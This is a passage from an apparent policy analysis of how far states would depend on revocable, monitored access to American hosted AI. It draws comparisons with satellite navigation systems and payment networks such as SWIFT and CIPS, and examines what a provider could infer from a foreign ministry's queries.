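Legal control is the part of the theory that fits best. American companies develop the best closed models and keep the weights on computers they control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. Duffy writes in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* that three American companies also control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure services.

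Washington now has the institutions as well. The June 2026 order applied a 2018 export control law to AI models, using the kind of power that Farrell and Newman had found missing for the internet. The government has also acted without a formal order. In spring 2026 the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. According to Chicago Policy Review, OpenAI also limited an early release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The panopticon effect applies too, because an AI provider can read its customers' questions, which may reveal far more than a payment record.

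The theory explains less well how hubs form in AI. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but a hospital gains almost nothing when another hospital chooses the same AI model. AI is concentrated mainly because frontier models are expensive to train. Leaving an AI service is also easier than leaving SWIFT, because a ministry can change models without persuading anyone else to follow.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, contrasts network power with an older idea, associated with the economist Albert Hirschman, of dependence in trade between two countries. Countries have more ways out of this two-sided dependence. A rival's dependence on American AI would look more like Hirschman's case. The network theory is still right about who has control, but it probably overstates how hard it would be for a customer to leave.

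Competition between providers only partly weakens the US government's control over access. The June order covered two models from one developer, and customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. To cut off a whole country, the government would have to restrict every leading American developer, which it could do because they are all under its jurisdiction. Buying from three American companies protects a recipient if one supplier goes bankrupt or a dispute arises with it, but not if the government orders all three to cut off access.

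Open-weight models do more to weaken this dependence. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026, Lawfare reported. Many customers seem to have found a substitute, though a government department could not switch as easily as the platform's users can. Farrell and Newman gave oil as an example of a market with too many sellers for anyone to control. Ordinary AI services are becoming more like oil, but the few models that are exceptionally good at hacking are still close to a chokepoint.

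Private ownership complicates the theory because it can make a cutoff either less or more likely. A developer wants foreign revenue and may resist a government order to stop serving foreign customers. It may also cut customers off for its own reasons, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it barred Chinese-owned companies that American law allowed it to serve. A recipient therefore has to worry that either the developer or its government will end the service.

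Drezner observed that private companies built many of the most successful networks, and that countries joined them with less suspicion than they felt towards a state enterprise such as Russia's Gazprom. An offer of monitored access from the American government would lose this advantage. China might be warier of an official service than of the same model bought quietly through a subsidiary.

### States that retaliate or withdraw

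Control over a hub does not guarantee that threats will work. Drezner warned that commentators were calling almost anything "weaponized", and pointed to the uneven record of such coercion. Russia won few lasting concessions by threatening its neighbours' gas supplies. American financial sanctions did not make Iran or Venezuela concede, although the threat of sanctions did work on European allies. Drezner argues that a state that controls a hub is more likely to attempt coercion, because it needs fewer partners and loses less by trying, but that these attempts fail for much the same reasons as other sanctions.

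Drezner also expected such power to be fragile where technology changes quickly and more durable where a competitor must first spend enormous sums. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where a new entrant needs billions of dollars but methods improve so fast that a given level of ability soon becomes cheap. A chokepoint at the frontier may therefore be very strong for several months and then nearly worthless, unless the provider keeps improving its models.

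*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether American control over chip technology is as effective against China as its advocates claim. Lawfare is blunter. It notes that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls, and suggests that the controls may have sped this up. The controls may well have encouraged Chinese companies to find substitutes, but nobody knows how small the gap would be if those companies had been free to buy all the chips they wanted.

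Farrell and Newman expected other states to respond. A target can isolate itself from a network, build a replacement or find a hub of its own to use in return. They give the early example of Germany, which worked on wireless telegraphy before the First World War because Britain dominated the undersea cables.

In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) examine how a state comes to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. They analysed policy documents and more than half a million articles on science and technology from Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. They found that official opinion turned towards self-reliance after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013, and again after Washington began isolating Chinese technology companies in 2018, although China had been exposed to both dangers for years. They argue that a "knowledge shock" makes a known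 or unsuspected weakness so vivid that leaders can align agencies with different priorities.

This amends the 2019 theory, which explained power mainly by the shape of the network. The two shocks also closely match the theory's two effects, since Snowden's disclosures revealed the panopticon and the technology restrictions were a chokepoint. Chinese newspapers reflect what the state wants said, so they are better evidence of official policy than of private belief, but official policy would decide whether China accepted monitored access.

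China can also retaliate. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025) summarises an article by Farrell and Newman, which argues that the United States must adapt to a world in which other powers hold chokepoints too. The American secretary of state had just conceded that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Drezner had judged that China weakened its long-run leverage by refusing to export them to Japan in 2010, because buyers looked for other suppliers, but in 2025 buyers evidently still depended on China. If Washington ended China's access to AI, Beijing could threaten American factories by withholding rare earths. Very few other recipients could retaliate in this way.

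### Making a cutoff less costly

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy for countries that cannot build frontier models themselves. No layer is enough alone, but together they are meant to ensure that losing a foreign service leaves a country with weaker AI instead of none.

- Governments should negotiate guarantees of continued access, much as they do for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its word.
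- They should control inference for their most sensitive work by running models on machines at home. This costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier.
- They should keep open-weight models as a reserve, with the files stored locally because a download site can close as easily as an API. Adapting one to a national language or a specialised field costs less than ten million dollars.
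- Small countries should pool their money for regional computing centres. One recent example is a supercomputer in India, built with American chips and paid for by the United Arab Emirates.

They also recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly practise switching to the backup. They want continued spending on skilled people and on basic security, such as prompt repairs and better password control. They think that for a poor country, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

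The strategy is sensible, and many states can afford the technical layers, but these layers are less independent than they look. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A ministry that moves from an American API to its own data centre may only be replacing its dependence on a model with dependence on chips. Even a state that holds the weights needs enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3, and replacing a nationwide service would take many times that number.

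Relying on open-weight models also creates dependence. China could stop publishing its best ones, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese ones. ORF Middle East adds that published weights do not reveal the training data or rule out a hidden backdoor, and concludes that buyers are choosing between two kinds of dependence. However, a country can keep running weights it already has, whatever either government decides.

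Even a well-prepared country like Britain still depends on foreign AI services. Its public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in a year, to 21 exaFLOPS, and it has one of the best institutes for testing models. But its main AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. When the two models were withdrawn in June, Britain lost access to them along with everyone else.

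A rival would have to adapt the strategy. China already has the domestic models, data centres and engineers that the middle layers require. Russia or Iran could use an American service alongside Chinese open weights, but would have to rely on China for the reserve. Neither country could expect the exemptions that Woodward and Rogoyski want for allies.

Keeping a substitute in reserve also weakens one of the reasons for offering access. The threat of a cutoff deters a rival from stealing the weights only if the cutoff would hurt, and a good substitute makes it hurt less. A prudent recipient would still refuse to start using the service without one, even though the provider would prefer that it had no easy substitute.

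### Whether dependence restrains both sides

Liberal theorists of international relations have long seen dependence as a source of peace. If two countries profit from an exchange, each has a reason not to disrupt it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several hubs and that lopsided dependence tends to even out over time. Nye later applied the idea to computer security, arguing that a state whose systems are entangled with a rival's is less likely to launch an attack that could damage both.

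An American cutoff would also hurt Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, the Chicago Policy Review essay, argues that foreign sales pay for the next models and spread American technical standards, and that every unpredictable restriction strengthens the case for alternatives. Within days of the June shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, presented the episode as a result of relying too much on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A rival would draw that lesson at least as readily as a close ally did.

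A state that provides the service also has a long-term reason to threaten a cutoff more often than it carries one out. It can repeat the threat, but once it ends the service, it loses most of its leverage because the recipient moves to something else.

Commercial losses and mutual dependence are real but rather weak deterrents to cutting off hosted AI. The developer would lose the revenue, but the US government would make the decision, and in June it acted despite the commercial damage. Companies also sometimes give up revenue, as Anthropic did when it banned Chinese-owned firms. Drezner cites research finding that mutual dependence reduces conflict between states but that lopsided dependence undermines this effect, and a country that only buys AI depends on its supplier far more than the supplier depends on it. The US need for China's rare earths would probably restrain Washington more than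 the loss of Chinese subscription fees. A recipient with neither money nor minerals to offer could expect little protection of this kind.

Restraint also depends on what each side expects. Tan and colleagues summarise the political scientist Dale Copeland's view that a state's attitude to trade depends on whether it expects the other side to keep trading. A recipient that expects the service to last has a reason to protect it, but if it expects to lose access in the next crisis, it has a reason to take what it can first, for instance by saving the model's answers to train its own models.

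### What a rival has to fear

An ally mostly fears being affected by a restriction aimed at someone else. It can expect its diplomats to be heard, and Chicago Policy Review predicts that close allies will bargain for better models, shorter delays and protection against sudden withdrawal. A rival has to assume that it would be the target, probably during a confrontation over something unrelated to AI, when the disruption would do it the most harm.

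A rival state would also have little prospect of ending a cutoff by making concessions. Drezner describes a paradox of sanctions in which states are keenest to impose them on the targets least likely to yield. A country that expects more conflict with its opponent is reluctant to make concessions because they would weaken it in the next dispute. A rival may therefore be unable to safely make the concessions that an ally could make to restore its service.

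The difference between an ally's dependence and a rival's is clearest in cyber defence. When Britain uses an American model to search its networks for flaws, it is mostly worried about attackers from Russia, China and criminal groups. China would be relying on a country whose own intelligence services are among the likeliest to attack it. The provider could end the service just before an operation, and might know from earlier queries which systems China had not yet repaired. American models are furthest ahead in network defence, and access would be most valuable to China there, but a careful Chinese official would also be least willing to trust an American model with that work.

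## How states replaced foreign satellite navigation and payment systems

By the late 1990s, most of the world relied on the American GPS satellites for navigation and on SWIFT, a Belgian company, for messages between banks. Foreign governments could interfere with both services, and several states later built their own. We can use these histories to test the claim that revocable access drives users to build replacements. If the claim is right, officials should have expressed a fear of losing access when they decided to build, not only after their system had succeeded.

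### GPS and its degraded civilian signal

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS). Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its own position from the signals of at least four satellites. The receiver sends nothing back, so the military cannot see who is using the system or cut off one user while serving another nearby.

The operator could, however, make the signal worse for every civilian. Until 2000 the United States added deliberate errors to it, a practice called Selective Availability. This limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, according to *Inside Galileo*, the recollections of Hein, a German engineer who worked on Europe's system for over two decades. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000 and, in the *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), promised civilians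 up to ten times the accuracy. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, and it states on its page *Selective Availability* that it does not intend to use the feature again.

The United States gave foreigners a much better GPS service but could still take it away in a war zone. An official *GPS SA Factsheet* explained that the military could now degrade the signal in one region without affecting users elsewhere.

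### Europe's Galileo

Europe left the clearest record of why it built its own system. The European Commission proposed a satellite navigation programme in 1994, governments started to define the system in 1999, and transport ministers approved its construction in March 2002. The European Court of Auditors' report *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists political, economic and technological motives, the political one being an independent European capability. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a commission under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, urged Europe in 2000 not to depend on anyone else's space infrastructure for strategic or commercial purposes.

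Hein, who represented Germany in several of the planning groups, thinks many of the official arguments were poor and that the economic forecasts were driven more by political need than by analysis. Hein considers two motives sound: ending the GPS monopoly and winning a leading place in a technology the digital economy would depend on.

Europeans developed their own satellite navigation partly out of fear, but also because civilian access to GPS had created a market they wanted a share of. Lembke observes in *The Politics of Galileo* that European companies and officials had little incentive to develop satellite navigation until the United States opened GPS to civilians and wars broke out near Europe's borders.

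Washington removed the deliberate errors from GPS almost two years before European ministers approved Galileo's construction, but the better terms did not change their minds. The US also applied pressure in December 2001, when Paul Wolfowitz, its deputy defense secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal (AFP, 2001). The ministers concluded that a European system had "considerable political, strategic and economic importance" and went ahead once Germany dropped its opposition, according to Aviation Today (2002). *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) describes how the Americans had turned to cooperation by June 2004.

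The 2000 plan for Galileo put the total cost at €3.3 billion and the start of service in 2008. Private investors were to pay for most of the satellites and recover the money from users. Air & Space Magazine's *The Galileo Project* explains that they withdrew in 2007, when it became clear that the Pentagon would keep letting everyone use GPS for free. Taxpayers took over the bill, which by 2010 was projected to reach €22.2 billion over 20 years. ITS International reported a later estimate by the auditors of about $11 billion. These totals cover different periods and activities, so comparing them doesn't give the size of the overrun. But the cost of the development phase alone almost doubled, from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion.

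Galileo began service in 2016, eight years late. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reports over five billion smartphone users, and every new smartphone sold in the EU can now receive the signal. Nearly all of these phones also use GPS. The encrypted service for governments, which would matter most in a conflict, took longer. Wall's *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* reported that Europe expected to declare it operational only in 2026.

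Galileo also improved GPS, the service it was meant to rival. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was the best investment anyone had made in GPS, because the competition ended a period of stagnation.

### BeiDou and the missiles of 1996

The usual account traces BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. In that account, China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan and lost track of two, and Chinese officers blamed the United States for interfering with GPS. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports that a retired senior officer later said this episode prompted China to build its own system. The RNT Foundation's *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"* gives the same origin for BeiDou, while Andrews calls the incident "alleged".

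The dates do not support the story as the origin of China's satellite navigation system. China began work on the system in 1994, according to EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment, China's Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS*. That article attributes the work to an earlier humiliation in 1993, when the United States wrongly accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. *Satellite Supremacy* (Liu, 2020) traces it to military worries about foreign navigation in the 1980s and to Plan 863, a state technology programme of 1986.

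The technical claim is doubtful too. Selective Availability degraded GPS worldwide, and the American fact sheet issued after it ended described regional degradation as a new ability. If the United States had switched off GPS to stop the missiles in 1996, users far from Taiwan would probably have noticed. American ships could have jammed the signal locally, but missiles also go off course without interference.

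The crisis may still have sped up the programme. One account in Andrews gives 1996 as the date of a decision to complete an independent system within 25 years, and the confrontation could well have brought a young programme more money and urgency.

China launched the first two satellites of its BeiDou navigation system in late 2000 and a third in 2003. *China's Satellite-Based Navigation System*, a technical analysis, found that the satellites could not match GPS for conventional military use, though they could make China's long-range nuclear missiles significantly more accurate. BeiDou began serving the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020. By then, press estimates put its cost at about $10 billion.

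Halfway through developing BeiDou, China tried sharing Europe's Galileo system. It signed a cooperation agreement in 2003, contributed money and joined technical working groups. Hein recalls that China's involvement diminished as BeiDou matured.

### NavIC and the Kargil war

In 1999, India fought Pakistani troops in the mountains around Kargil. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) states that during the fighting the United States denied India GPS access that would have revealed the Pakistani army's positions, and that the denial pushed India to create NavIC, its regional navigation system.

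That cannot be quite right, because a GPS receiver finds only its own position and cannot locate an enemy. Indian soldiers could also use the degraded civilian signal like anyone else. India may have asked for the accurate military signal, or for satellite photographs, and been refused. But the Indian defence analyst Lele (2016) knew of no official information in open sources about any such denial, only a few media references. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* also relies on newspaper articles and says only that the United States "reportedly" refused.

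India also moved slowly. The government approved the project in 2006, and Lele dates the start of development to around 2010. Meanwhile, India discussed taking a stake in Galileo. A general wish for military self-reliance explains this pace better than a wartime shock does, although the Kargil story may have helped justify the budget later.

NavIC had all seven of its planned satellites in orbit by 2016, but several of their atomic clocks failed. Another failure in 2026 left three working satellites, one short of the four needed to fix a position. A new satellite restored the service in December, according to Free Press Journal's *ISRO Scripts Space Success! NVS-03 Becomes Operational, NavIC Gets 4 Active Satellites* (2026). The head of India's space agency had warned that full service would need the entire constellation, The New Indian Express reported in *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation,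 but entire constellation best for full service* (2026). Lele told ThePrint that India's armed forces still rely on GPS and Russia's GLONASS, while China's no longer need a foreign system.

### GLONASS and the states that built nothing

GLONASS is a poor test of the claim because it was a counterpart to GPS from the beginning, not a replacement for it. The Soviet Union started it in 1976, before GPS was in service, because it wanted its own military system. Russia declared it operational in 1993 and had 24 satellites in orbit by the end of 1995, but failed to pay for new satellites as the old ones wore out, and by 2001 only about six still worked.

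Russia then spent roughly $5 billion to restore the full constellation by 2011, even though the United States was offering everyone an accurate signal for free. The restoration is therefore better evidence for the claim than the original programme.

| System | Best-supported motive | Start | Working service | Years | Cost | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Cold War military need | 1976 | 1993 | 17 | About $5 billion for the restoration | Runs beside GPS |
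| BeiDou | Military independence | 1994 | 2012 in Asia, 2020 worldwide | 18 and 26 | About $10 billion | Chinese forces can do without GPS |
| Galileo | Independence and industry | 1999 | 2016 | 17 | €3.3 billion planned, €22.2 billion later projected over 20 years | Over five billion smartphone users, nearly all of whom also use GPS |
| NavIC | Military self-reliance | 2006 | 2016 | 10 | About $300 million approved at the start | Four working satellites, while the armed forces use GPS and GLONASS |

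None of these programmes followed a confirmed denial of GPS. Knowing that Washington could interfere was enough to make a few large powers with military or industrial ambitions build their own systems. Well over a hundred other countries had the same revocable access and built nothing comparable. The risk of losing access therefore seems to push a state towards building its own system only if it is rich, has the engineers and can imagine fighting without American approval.

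### SWIFT and the banks it cut off

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, founded by banks in 1973, that carries payment messages between them. The banks move the money themselves by adjusting accounts they hold with each other. More than 11,500 institutions use SWIFT, according to *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS* (Zhou, 2026). Unlike the operator of GPS, SWIFT knows who its users are and can disconnect a single bank.

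SWIFT has disconnected banks several times under government pressure. In March 2012 the European Union required it to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks, most of which returned in 2016 after the nuclear agreement with Iran. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some of them again because the United States had restored its sanctions, although European governments opposed that policy. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks, and more banks followed.

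Iran has twice been cut off from foreign payment systems, so it had as strong a motive as any country to build its own. But it never built a network that many foreign banks wanted to join, because few would risk American penalties to deal with it. It sold oil through intermediaries, bartered goods, and in 2023 linked its domestic bank messaging system to Russia's.

### Russia's SPFS and Mir

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western politicians discussed cutting it off from SWIFT. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, told parliament in April 2022 that the bank had developed its own messaging system, SPFS, in response to the threat. SPFS started in test mode in 2014, and TASS dates its full operation to 2017.

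Russia therefore had a working substitute five years before it needed one, but few foreign organisations had joined it. When Nabiullina spoke, a month after the cut-off, SPFS had 52 foreign users in 12 countries, as TASS reported in *Some 52 entities from 12 states have joined Russian analogue of SWIFT*. The cut-off then brought in more. Later in 2022, a central bank official counted over 100 foreign users out of 440, according to Rappler. By the end of 2024, SPFS had 584 users, including 177 foreign ones from 24 countries, according to TASS. Its total membership was about a twentieth of SWIFT's.

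SPFS also has a technical limit. The Bank of Russia explains that the system carries only messages, so it works well only between banks that already have accounts or similar arrangements with each other. A foreign bank that closed its Russian accounts for fear of sanctions would gain nothing by connecting. The EU has also made joining riskier by extending sanctions to SPFS in June 2024 and to Russia's payment cards in October 2025, according to Interfax headlines.

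Russia's Mir payment cards did much better at home than abroad. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks under American sanctions. Russia set up a national card operator that year, issued the first Mir cards in December 2015 and later required public employees and pensioners to be paid through Mir. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, shops could still take cards because the national operator already processed domestic payments. BTW Media cites a central bank figure of 493.9 million Mir cards in April 2026, more than three for every resident.

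Mir replaced the foreign networks inside Russia because the government could tell people and shops to use it, but the government had no such power abroad. In 2022 several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir after the US Treasury warned them that they risked sanctions.

### China's CIPS

The Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, settles international payments in yuan. China announced it in 2012 and opened it in 2015, mainly to encourage foreigners to use its currency. Chinese banks still had access to SWIFT, but the exclusion of Iranian and later Russian banks gave China an obvious reason to expand an alternative.

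CIPS grew from 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at its launch to 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants at the end of August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). Direct participants hold accounts in the system, and indirect participants reach it through them. CIPS settled 180.2 trillion yuan in 2025, only 3 percent more than the year before. In the first ten months of 2026 it settled 182.8 trillion yuan, according to ifeng Finance's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 will be about 22 percent higher than in 2025.

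Some of this growth, especially the March 2026 peak, reflects a wish to escape American pressure. FXC Intelligence (2026) noted that daily volume reached a record that month, after the US attacks on Iran, amid reports of more oil trade in yuan and renewed American threats of sanctions. By May the daily average had fallen by over a quarter, to 5 percent above its level a year earlier. Much of the longer-term growth comes from ordinary business such as bond investment, which now accounts for 46 percent of cross-border yuan transactions, according to a Goldman Sachs finding cited by Ifeng Finance.

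CIPS has not replaced SWIFT. It still sends the messages for a large share of its transactions through SWIFT, according to FXC Intelligence, so cutting China off from SWIFT would also disrupt part of CIPS. But more yuan payments seem to be bypassing SWIFT. The yuan's share of payments recorded by SWIFT has fallen from a peak of 4.7 percent in July 2024, while CIPS has been setting records. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor puts the yuan's share of world payments at 6 to 7 percent once CIPS and transfers inside banks are included. SWIFT's data put it at 3 to 4 percent. Both figures are far below the dollar's share, which is about half of the payments made through SWIFT.

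### European payment projects

Europe has twice tried to reduce American control over its payments. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed a single transaction, for medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. European companies had more business in the United States than in Iran and would not risk losing it.

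A group of European banks has had more success with Wero, a phone payment service that began in 2024 and had over 40 million users in 2025. The banks want an alternative to American card and phone payment companies, but they had not been cut off from those companies when they started Wero, and most of their customers still carry Visa or Mastercard.

| System | Trigger | Start | Working service | Years | Recent use | Relation to the original |
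|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPFS | Threat of a SWIFT cut-off | 2014 | 2017 | 3 | 584 organisations at the end of 2024 | Substitute for banks that lost SWIFT |
| Mir | Card companies drop several banks | 2014 | 2015 | 1 | 493.9 million cards in April 2026 | Replaced foreign networks inside Russia |
| CIPS | Promotion of the yuan | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 182.8 trillion yuan in ten months of 2026 | Runs beside SWIFT and partly through it |
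| INSTEX | American sanctions on Iran | 2019 | 2020 | 1 | Closed in 2023 | Replaced nothing |
| Wero | Reliance on American companies | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | Over 40 million users in 2025 | Runs beside American cards |

Payment systems consist mostly of software, data centres and contracts, so they cost far less than satellites and take much less time to build. The slow part is persuading others to join. Navigation systems took 10 to 26 years to build, but anyone with a suitable receiver could use them from the first day.

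In both satellite navigation and payments, the threat of losing access was enough to make a capable state start building its own system. Use of these systems depended more on actual cut-offs. Foreign banks joined SPFS, Russia's financial messaging system, in large numbers only after 2022, and Russia's Mir card network became indispensable when the American card companies left. Regulation can also increase use, as with the European requirement that smartphones support Galileo.

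### How far the comparison with AI holds

A navigation system needs upkeep, as Russia and India learned, but it does not go out of date quickly. Galileo's designers decided in 2000 what it should do, and people still wanted it when it was delivered 16 years later. A frontier model, by contrast, loses its lead within months. NavIC's satellites are designed to last ten years. Over the same ten years, a country that wanted a new model every seven months, roughly the gap between Chinese and American models, would have to train about 17.

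For a country without strong developers, this makes a foreign frontier model much harder to replace than GPS, so the provider keeps its leverage for longer. An American provider would lose its leverage over China sooner, because Chinese developers already train new models at this pace and could probably match a withdrawn model within a year. If China had lost GPS in 1996, it would have waited 24 years for a global system of its own.

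Because AI models become outdated quickly, a pause in development also does more harm than a pause in a satellite programme. India neglected its navigation satellites and then restored the service with a single launch. An AI developer that stopped work for three years while its government used an American model would lose its engineers and resume far behind. A state that receives monitored access therefore has more reason to keep its own programme running from the start than GPS users had.

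A payment network needs other members to be useful, but a country can use its own AI model alone. The provider's threat to cut off access is therefore weaker than it is with payments, and a capable recipient is more likely to build its own model. Penalties on foreign partners limited the use of Russia's SPFS messaging system and Mir cards abroad, but they would do little against a model that a country uses only at home.

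An AI service is more like SWIFT than GPS in that its provider can single out individual users. The United States could not use GPS to watch a Chinese ministry or deny the signal to that ministry alone, but an American AI company could do both. Even an anonymous signal that everyone shared did not reassure China or Europe, so a rival would probably want its own AI system more than they wanted their own satellite navigation.

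A low price makes a foreign system harder to replace. Free GPS drove away Galileo's private investors, and a cheap American model could take customers from the recipient state's own developers. This would slow replacement most in countries where AI development is privately funded. A government determined to have its own system can pay for one, as the EU did with Galileo.

Users can also combine systems. A phone gets a better position by using several constellations at once, and a ministry can send some tasks to a foreign model and others to a domestic one. A state can therefore accept access without giving up its own models. China joined Galileo while it was developing BeiDou, and finished BeiDou anyway, although Europe was a much less threatening partner than the United States would be. That precedent offers little encouragement to American officials who hope that monitored access would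 persuade China to slow its own AI programme, and China would more likely use American models alongside its own.

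## What the provider learns from a rival's queries

Unlike the operator of GPS, the provider of a hosted AI model can read its users' questions, because the model normally processes them in readable form.

### What the host can see

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the developer's computers, but those computers decrypt it on arrival. The developer can then read the prompt, any uploaded files and the answer. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, the developer can also see the documents it opens and the code it runs. The developer also knows which accounts send requests, from which networks, when and how often. In a dedicated government service, the accounts would probably carry the names of the agencies using them.

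Encryption on the link is meant to keep out third countries, but even this protection has become less certain. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. A recipient would want that move completed before it sent anything important.

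Chinese officials have already given an American company useful intelligence by accident. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish regular reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to the reports, one province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics and named the AI models the teams ran on their own machines. One report also showed that the work was going badly, since fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received more than 300 shares or comments.

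In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without it. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags online. OpenAI's lead investigator said the user's activity "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

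OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports, and officials writing for their superiors may exaggerate. Still, the teams seem to have done most of their AI work on local models, and OpenAI learned about that work because someone asked its model for help with the reports.

### A month of questions from one ministry

That user pasted the secrets into the chat window, but a more careful ministry could reveal its plans without uploading any secret documents. For example, staff at a commerce ministry preparing to restrict exports of germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and night-vision equipment, might ask the model only about published material.

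| Week | Department | Request | What the host could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistics | Summarise public customs data on germanium, by destination | The ministry wants to know who depends on the metal |
| 2 | Legal | Compare other countries' export licences and explain the security exception in trade law | It is considering licences and expects a legal challenge |
| 3 | Budget | Estimate what a 60 percent fall in sales would do to three mines | It has a rough size for the cut |
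| 4 | Press | Translate "temporary licensing measures" into English, Japanese and German | An announcement is near, and Japan and Germany will be affected |

The customs data is public, but only the provider knows that a ministry asked for it just before the ministry's lawyers started reading about export licences. The provider also sees when requests arrive. If the legal department usually stops sending them at six and is now sending them after midnight, a decision is probably close.

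A short calculation shows how weak clues add up. Suppose an analyst initially gives the restriction a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each of the four requests is four times as likely if a restriction is coming as if it is not. The odds become

(1/19) × 4⁴ = 256/19, or about 13.5 to 1,

which is a probability of 93 percent. This treats the clues as independent. If they overlap so much that they are worth only two independent ones, the probability is 46 percent. Even that would justify telling manufacturers to stock up on germanium.

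The recipient could send all its traffic through one national gateway that removes department names and delays requests at random. This would hide who asked and when, though the provider could still read the questions. The gateway would also make it harder for the provider to notice that several requests belong to one weapons project.

### When the provider's government wants the data

In the United States, the best-known power to obtain such data is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. Michigan Public (2026) reported that American agencies use Section 702 on hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and that the government says more than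 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The law also covers companies that provide remote computing, so it very probably applies to hosted AI.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection under existing court orders can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, Congress was still arguing about whether to renew it. Companies must obey the directives they have already received, and the court can hold them in contempt if they defy an order to comply, according to *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

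Permanently ending Section 702 would do little to protect a rival government from American surveillance. The American government would then generally need an individual order, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the service in question. That requirement would meaningfully protect a foreign student, but a foreign ministry is plainly part of a foreign power.

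According to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general can also authorise up to a year of surveillance without the court's approval, if it targets channels that only foreign powers use and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A dedicated service for one government might meet those conditions better than an ordinary API that Americans also use. A recipient that negotiates a dedicated service as part of a better contract could therefore make its queries legally easier to intercept.

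Companies' promises about confidentiality and deletion cannot override these powers. Anthropic's confidentiality promise has an exception for legal orders. Deleting logs after 30 days limits how far back an order can reach, but the government can also demand messages as they arrive.

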